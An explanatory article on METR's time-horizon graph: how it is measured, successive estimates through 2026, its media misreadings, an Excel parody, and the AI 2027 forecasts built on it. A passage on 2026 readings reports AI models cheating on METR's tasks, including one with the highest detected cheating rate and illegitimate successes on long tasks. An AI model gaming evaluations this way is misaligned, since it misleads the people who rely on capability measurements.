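# The METR time-horizon graph as a meme of AI progress

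## What the graph measures

The METR graph plots the length of task each leading AI model can complete against the model's release date. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, though many people misread it as the time the model spends, which is usually much shorter. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do without human help. It published the first version of the graph in March 2025, alongside a paper by its staff. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the length of software task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

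The paper addresses a problem with ordinary AI benchmarks, which typically produce a percentage of correct answers that has no meaning outside the benchmark. As models improve, each benchmark also approaches saturation, the point at which models pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Benchmark scores therefore could not place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as a 2025 model that writes working programs. The paper uses human working time as a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, unless another rate is given.

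### From tasks to a time horizon

The graph was originally based on a suite of 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person from about a minute to around 30 hours. One of the shorter tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. RE-Bench added seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password.

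Without the simple, one-step SWAA tasks, the graph would begin in 2023. Models older than GPT-4 failed every task longer than a minute, so HCAST and RE-Bench could not distinguish between them. An early version of the analysis, with nine models from 2023 and 2024, gave a doubling time (the number of months in which the best models' time horizon doubles) of about six months, or three without the 2023 models. That estimate was too unstable to extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to 2019, and did so before seeing how any AI performed on them.

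The human baseline is the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs for each task. For HCAST, METR used professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other participants' times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. METR employees did the SWAA tasks themselves, against a timer that stopped as soon as they chose an answer. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work.

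The people timed on the tasks were experts in their fields but new to the particular project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR updates the graph, therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, with about eight runs per task, and scored every run as a pass or a fail. Partial progress on a hard task usually counts as a fail. The models did worse on tasks that took humans longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in their average success rate across the suite.

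The last step turns a model's passes and fails into one number. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Their equation uses logarithms, and is equivalent to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half for any β. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the model's record.

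Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the first is rounded to an hour, the second is a quarter of it, so β equals 1 and the equation becomes p = 60 / (60 + t), with t in minutes. The predicted success rate is then 67% on a 30-minute task, which is half the horizon, 20% on a four-hour task, and 11% on an eight-hour task, which is eight times the horizon. Measured success rates fell somewhat more sharply than the equation predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement released with the paper, reported success rates of almost 100% on tasks under four minutes and below 10% on tasks over about four hours.

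A model's 50% success rate at a given task length combines consistent results on some tasks with mixed results on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. In the March 2025 data it was roughly a fifth of the 50% figure, but it grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 213 days compared with 212 for the 50% figure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

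### The line through the points

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which was 212 days, or seven months, in the March 2025 paper, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

The graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal numbers of hours. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14, and 32 after 35. Each doubling takes the same time and has the same height on the logarithmic axis, so this exponential growth appears as a straight line. On a linear axis, the step from 16 to 32 hours is sixteen times as tall as the step from one to two, so the line looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. That upturn does not mark an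 acceleration, because the doubling time is constant throughout. If the doubling time shrank, growth would be superexponential, and the line would bend upward even on the logarithmic axis.

METR found that an exponential fitted the readings from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line on the linear axis or a hyperbola, which is one form of superexponential growth. An S-shaped trend that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, since its early part looks just like an exponential. METR did not fit one because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

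Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Seven months gives about 3.3 times a year, four months gives 8 times, and 3.6 months gives about 10 times. Revisions to the doubling time that look small therefore make a large difference when the line is extended, as METR did when it projected month-long tasks by around 2030.

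The slope is also better supported than any single point. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon rises together, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check, published in late November 2026, varied the human times but not the tasks, and METR had changed the task suite twice by then.

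### The readings since 2025

On the original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds, the first GPT-4 about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes the suite more accurately by adding "Software" to the title. METR kept adding models through 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes.

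The 95% confidence interval on Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the method's limits that it meant those error bars to be taken seriously. They come from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the tasks and runs to see how far the answer moves. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a resample that happened to favour the ones Opus 4.5 could do gave a far higher horizon. The shape of the curve relating success rate to task length widened the interval further. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter. So wide a gap means the curve is flat and crosses the 50%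 line at a shallow angle, so a few extra passes or fails move the crossing point a long way.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which made only a small difference. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

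The new task suite lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which steepened the trend line. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so the estimated growth rate rose from about 4.6-fold a year to about 7-fold. METR attributed this to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks. Some of the faster pace that people noticed in early 2026 therefore came from the change in the test rather than from new models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that figure combines results from both suites, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing them on the new tasks.

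In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows noise, and the estimate dropped to about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tabulates METR's data file, gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the corrected estimate and a corrected doubling time of 129 days since 2023. The table below lists the successive 50% estimates.

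| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1, as first published | Time Horizon 1.1, after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | about 4.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 14.5 h | about 12.0 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | | | about 17.4 h |

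Only figures in the same column are directly comparable. The horizon appears to have grown more than sixfold between GPT-5's old figure and Opus 4.6's first one, but it grew only about fourfold when both models are measured on the January suite. Opus 4.5's figure ended up almost where it began because two opposing changes happened to nearly cancel out.

By spring 2026, the task suite was close to saturation. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it described the horizon as at least 16 hours and put a notice on the page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The data file gives an estimate of 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours, but this is best read as above the range the suite can reliably measure.

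Cheating then prevented METR from getting a reliable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had a higher detected rate of cheating on the tasks than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not endorse any of these estimates. Cheating affected other models too. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

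On November 20, 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with an update that used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on these tasks and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The update also tried out more open-ended work, on which models did less well. Newsroom America's report on the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), misstated the original plot's doubling time as four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the rate since 2023 on the second suite.

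November's 27-hour estimate is not comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from harder tasks. Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April was also already beyond what the old suite could reliably measure. The increase from 17.4 to 27 hours is therefore not a measured gain of 55%. Doubling the April figure every 3.6 months would give around 70 hours by November, but for the same reasons the shortfall is not evidence of a slowdown. Measuring the real gain would require testing both models on the same tasks.

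## How the graph spread, and how it is misread and parodied

People shared the METR graph with few of these qualifications. By early 2026 it had become a meme, an image that people copy for what it stands for, often without its original explanation. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Derek Thompson (2026) adapted Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He proposed that a measure that becomes a meme loses precision as it gains popularity. Many people retelling the result described the time horizon as how long an AI can work, or simply as how good AI is.

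### From a thread to the business pages

METR announced the graph on March 19, 2025, in a thread of 11 posts on X. METR (2025) opened by asking when AI systems would be able to carry out long projects independently, and called the seven-month doubling a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace, usually given as every two years. Later writers relied on this comparison, which METR had applied only to the length of tasks.

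Dharmesh (2025) dropped that restriction in a March newsletter, telling readers that the capabilities of AI in general were doubling every seven months, more than three times as fast as Moore's law. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper made no claim about tasks in general. None of the social media posts he had seen considered that a trend in software might not hold elsewhere. METR was also more modest in its launch post, writing that the best agents of the day could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

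Other readers cared less about software than about when AI would match people at most intellectual work, a milestone usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the week of the launch, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, called the graph the most important one for forecasting AI, and perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that AGI could come soon. He also gave reasons for doubt, including that real jobs are vaguer than benchmark tasks, but ended by advising readers not to bet against straight lines on a graph.

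*Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast with METR's chief executive, uses nearly the same phrase. Barnes and the host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it a month before the launch. Wiblin first said that models had an even chance of completing a one-hour task, but in summing up he said two hours, and concluded that AI able to improve itself could arrive within two years. Barnes said that the scientist in her wanted to add caveats to the two-hour number, then agreed that two years would not be surprising. Many other people first came across the graph through *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 that based part of its forecast on it.

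In July 2025 METR published rougher estimates from nine other benchmarks, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months and a median of about four. An X account called AI Safety Memes announced that progress was speeding up, and recommended the chart to anyone with a loved one suffering from "Exponential Slope Blindness". David Orban (2025) reposted this as confirmation of a hypothesis he had published days earlier, and said the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. But seven months was the six-year trend on METR's own tasks, and four was the median across the other benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't show a drop. METR made a separate point in the same thread that was better evidence of a faster pace: recent models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the old trend.

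The reactions grew stronger in December, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 with a time horizon of nearly five hours. The next day, Shashwat Goel complained in *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) that two popular AI safety researchers had already revised their expectations massively because of this one result. Goel wrote that 14 prompts had ruled AI discourse that year, because the suite contained only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that separated the leading models for most of 2025. Goel also suspected that the graph was influencing large investments, but acknowledged not having been in any boardrooms.

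Investors were quoting the graph. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, subtitled *This is AGI* and published on January 14, called the performance of long-running agents the one exponential curve to bet on. It extended METR's seven-month doubling trend to tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. By late February, after METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, local radio was covering the updates. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the tech world seemed on some days to be preoccupied with the latest change to one graph.

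In April 2026 Kevin Roose of the New York Times profiled METR in an article that The Star also published, as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). He compared the graph to Moore's law and to the analyst Mary Meeker's slides, which moved markets during the internet boom. He wrote that people studied it "with Talmudic intensity" and that it might be only a slight exaggeration to say it was holding up the global stock market. He also compared it to a Rorschach test. Optimists cited it as proof that AGI was near, and people worried about AI safety cited it as proof that catastrophe was near.

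The stock-market line is best taken as a joke. Nobody has shown how much money the graph has moved, and AI companies had other good news for investors, starting with their revenue. In Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast episode from the same month, METR's president Chris Painter said that investment firms did not contact METR very often. Enthusiasm among retail investors was easier to find. The co-host Tracy Alloway recalled a Reddit post of the latest Opus chart on which one of the first comments asked how to invest in OpenAI, although Anthropic makes Opus.

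Alloway also said she rarely heard anyone mention the safety purpose of METR's work. Painter said that when METR started, the most convincing reason not to fear AI systems going rogue was that they could not do much, and METR wanted a measure that would show when that stopped being true. Asked about investors, Painter said that if AI research is going to automate itself, it is better for everyone to know, including Wall Street.

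### Why this chart

AI companies publish dozens of charts with every new model, and most are soon forgotten. METR's graph stood out because its vertical axis uses hours of human work, a unit people understand without training. Barnes said in the podcast that the aim was a meaningful y-axis. But the unit also leads to misreadings. A reader who sees "12 hours" next to the name of an AI model will naturally assume that the model worked for that long, not that the task would take a human that long.

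The points also fell on a line, and Barnes told Roose that METR had not expected the trend to be so clear or so straight. The graph circulates in two forms. On a logarithmic axis, the trend is a straight line that is easy to extend past the data. On a linear axis, the same data look like explosive growth, and the Odd Lots hosts were referring to this version when they called the line almost vertical.

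Finally, METR kept updating the graph. The update log on its time-horizon page records new models on 14 dates between April 2025 and May 2026, roughly one a month. An ordinary paper makes news once, but each major release raised the question of where the new model would land on the graph, and the companies had a score to beat. METR warns on the same page that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. For instance, it had no published figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it added Claude Mythos Preview.

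### What people get wrong

METR's staff started correcting misreadings of the graph in early 2026. In January Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote a note for METR because he thought many people were overstating the precision of the measurements and drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR published a page answering common questions on February 6. That month MIT Technology Review ran an article calling the graph the most misunderstood in AI. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine's Grace Huckins that there were "a bunch of ways" in which people were reading too much into it, as Thompson later reported.

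The most common mistake is to take the time horizon for the time an AI can work alone. Joe Weisenthal, co-host of Odd Lots, admitted on air that when he first saw 11 hours and 59 minutes beside Claude Opus 4.6, he assumed the model could work for that long and come back with an answer. Joel Becker of METR replied that the graph plots the difficulty of tasks, which METR measures by how long they take people. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in stages.

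Sequoia Capital interpreted the time horizon both correctly and incorrectly in a single essay. It correctly based its forecast on tasks that take human experts a day or a year, but later told company founders that their agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes today. That figure is close to the 27-minute 80% horizon that METR had just measured for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 27 minutes are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. "Reliably" is also generous, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails one attempt in five.

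The confusion is understandable, because agents do sometimes run for hours. Wiblin recalled that in December 2025 programmers were posting whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours of independent work. But a model's running time doesn't determine its place on METR's axis. Doing more tasks of the same length doesn't raise its time horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

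A second mistake is to treat the number as more precise than it is. Kwa wrote in the January note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, Kwa saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, though much of the excitement over each new dot is about differences of that size.

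Some writers noticed the error bars but misinterpreted them. The newsletter Natural 20 reported the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, and cited the confidence interval's upper limit of 98 hours, more than two working weeks, as a further reason for alarm. The limit was that high because the suite has too few long tasks, and the March correction lowered it to about 61 hours with no change in the model.

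Kwa put more weight on the slope than on the exact horizon of any particular model. He still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it does little to help readers who follow the graph one model at a time.

People also read the graph as covering all work. Coast FM correctly described it as an assessment of software development, but then summed up the trend as AI getting twice as good roughly every seven months. Horizons can be far shorter outside software. For example, Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

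METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate a job, though it can sound that way because a working day is often eight hours. Besides the narrow range of tasks tested, METR points out that an experienced employee gets more done in a day than the newcomers it timed, and that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

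In the note for METR, Kwa added that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand every shorter task to an AI. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace an employee on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa wrote that there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person.

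A more careful version of the same leap concerns AI research, where the tasks at least resemble part of the job. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Rob Wiblin called the graph maybe the most-watched in AI. He warned against treating it as strong evidence that AI would soon run the AI companies, and admitted he had leaned that way in past episodes. Coding is only one part of AI research, and it takes up a shrinking share of staff time as models take it over.

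### Excel passes the test

The most elaborate joke about the graph is *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author applied METR's procedure to Microsoft Excel and found that the spreadsheet program was ahead of every AI model. The comedy depends on following the method closely:

| Step in METR's method | The Excel version |
|---|---|
| Collect tasks that a computer can score | 23 sums, from grocery receipts and payroll to inverting a 200-by-200 matrix |
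| Time skilled people on them | People work with pencil, paper and a basic calculator |
| Estimate the times for the longest tasks | About 11 months of full-time dice rolling to simulate someone's retirement savings; nobody checked |
| Give the model a scaffold so that it can act | A person types in the numbers and "contributes no cognition" |
| Score each attempt as a pass or a fail | Excel fails one task because it treats 1900 as a leap year, and another because the typist gets a repetitive strain injury at row 14,203 |
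| Fit a logistic curve and read off the horizon | The same fit, in live Excel formulas |

Excel passed 19 of the 23 tasks. Its 80% horizon was six and a half hours, compared with about three for Claude Mythos Preview, then the best AI model on METR's graph. Excel's 50% horizon was 54 working weeks. The confidence interval on the 80% figure ran from 18 seconds to infinity. The infinite upper bound is correct, because 12.7% of the bootstrap resamples included none of the four failures, and in those the fitted curve never falls.

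The author then extended the trend backwards. If the horizons of AI models double every four months, the trend predicts a horizon of about 10^-32 seconds for 1985, when Excel was first released, which puts Excel 36 orders of magnitude above the line. The author also offered another reading, that Excel's horizon has been flat for 41 years and is due for a rise. The author claimed to be alarmed either way, and raised the probability of a spreadsheet-induced catastrophe by 2035 from 0.1% to between 5% and 10%.

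The second half of the post is mostly serious. Two of the 23 tasks were dice simulations. Removing them cuts Excel's 50% horizon from 54 weeks to under four, and adding one more raises it to 436, though Excel itself hasn't changed. The author listed the same weaknesses in METR's graph, but said the post was aimed at everyone who revises a forecast or an investment case the same day because one dot has moved, not at METR, which the author praised for publishing its data, code and caveats.

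Kwa replied in the comments that most of the criticisms were not new, and the post linked to his own January list of them. His best objection was that the human times assumed work done by hand. Nobody in 1985 would have inverted a large matrix or run such a simulation that way, so the fair comparison was a programmer with a reasonably fast computer, who would need an hour or two instead of many weeks. This change removes most of Excel's lead. METR, unlike the post, generally gives its human participants the same tools as the agents. Kwa also noticed that the chart was labelled Excel 1.0, while the row limit that caused it to fail one task belonged to a modern version. The original was limited to 16,384 rows and would presumably have failed more tasks.

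One reader called this last correction beautiful. Another suggested that Excel had already become superintelligent and was saving its energy until the universe cooled.

Kwa also complained that an AI had apparently written the post, probably one of Anthropic's Claude models. The AI-text detector Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated, but the forum's automatic label for such posts had not appeared. Several commenters agreed, and some thought the idea was funnier than the execution. One wrote that after five minutes of reading it was still hard to tell whether the post came from METR, whether it was satire, and whether a human had been much involved. The same reader worried that Kwa would now feel obliged to answer every piece of AI-generated text about METR. Kwa said he had started his reply out of obligation, had finished it only because the row limit was funny, and would not find it funny a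 second time.

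## How AI 2027 and other forecasts used the graph

METR was the first to extrapolate its trend line. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 52 months, until mid-2029. METR's fitted line reaches 167 hours a little later because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the line.

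AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the paper's two reasons for choosing a month. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had written that an AI could write large software applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries if it could outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for a task. Second, new employees take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does.

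Copies of METR's announcement differ on when agents will handle much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. Some give "under five years" and others "under a decade". Doubling every seven months, a one-hour time horizon would reach two working weeks in under four years, so even the shorter forecast allows more time than the trend requires.

Forecasts based on the graph depend on which years of data they extend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gives a one-month horizon in 2030, while extending the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 gives one in 2027.

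### The model behind AI 2027

The same group published the best-known forecast to use the graph, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research, which leads to superintelligence within the year. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

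*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement, explained the date. It defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario, and Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR.

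AI 2027's simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts at 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon. The initial doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend, the 3.5 months seen since 2024 and the 2.5 months on another coding benchmark.

Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They thought growth might be superexponential because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and because the trend already seemed to have sped up.

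They disagreed far more about how long a time horizon an AI would need. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland thought an AI would need to handle about six months of real work, but he doubted that METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work, so he set the threshold on those tasks at ten years. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell. It also sped up progress over time to account for AI helping more with AI research. With these adjustments, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

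A second method, benchmarks and gaps, started from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. It then added time for abilities that RE-Bench barely tests, such as working in a very large codebase or without automatic feedback. One of those steps extrapolated the time horizon again. With this method, Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027.

After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland had an overall median of 2030 and Jurkovic had one of 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The scenario was therefore faster than most of the people behind the supplement expected. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because the forecasts have a long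 tail of late dates.

### What the shape of the curve does to the date

A horizon of 15 minutes has to double about 9.4 times to reach 167 hours. That takes 66 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 42 if each takes 4.5. If the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, the total time for n doublings is:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The 9.4 doublings then take 28 months. Starting from March 2025, the three versions reach a one-month horizon in September 2030, September 2028 and July 2027.

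On the superexponential curve, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so a horizon that started at one second would become infinite on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the two forecasters' thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out AI's help with research and the adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

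| 80% time horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 66 months | 42 months | 28 months |
| Jurkovic's 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 70 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland's 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 114 months | 73 months | 37 months |
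| Infinite | | never | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the superhuman coder by almost four years on the seven-month trend, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. This is partly why they could get similar dates from such different thresholds. It also means the forecast depends heavily on whether growth is superexponential, which METR's data could not settle.

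### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name online, examined the supplement and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast, but it kept spreading. titotal pointed out that the superexponential curve would produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if AI started with a time horizon of one nanosecond and needed to reach a trillion years. A Reddit user had run a similar test on the full simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

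titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation even if it breaks down later, but wanted strong reasons for using this one and found none. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued, for example, that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it was shrinking. titotal replied that this would make progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it really was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The 10% figure also had no uncertainty attached, despite its large effect on the result. And because the simulation assumed that AI would speed up research, even its "exponential" runs grew superexponentially.

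In the critique's most useful exercise, titotal fit other curves to METR's 11 points. Two of them, each with three adjustable numbers, matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each of which could be defended with a plausible story. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The two fastest reached Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours in mid-2026, but METR's measurements of public models that November were far below it.

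Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment at the time, and AI Futures Project published its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* several months later. The group paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was in how the code increased AI's contribution to research. Lifland estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would raise this to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code calculated 3.06.

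Correcting that error alone delayed the median by nine months. After the AI Futures Project made all the fixes that the two critics prompted and a few of its own, the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group argued that revisions of this size are normal in a young field, and that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but a two-year shift also shows that the original median deserved little confidence.

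The group kept the superexponential curve. It argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so if such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in METR's paper. The group also argued that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters them should advance quickly from one-year tasks to two-year tasks. It now thought 45% had been too low.

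These arguments support a bend somewhere, but give little evidence of whether it has begun. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated how much harder various jumps would be without first checking what this implied for the model. His estimates suggested that doublings shorten by about 7% between hours and weeks and by 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was probably too aggressive at short horizons.

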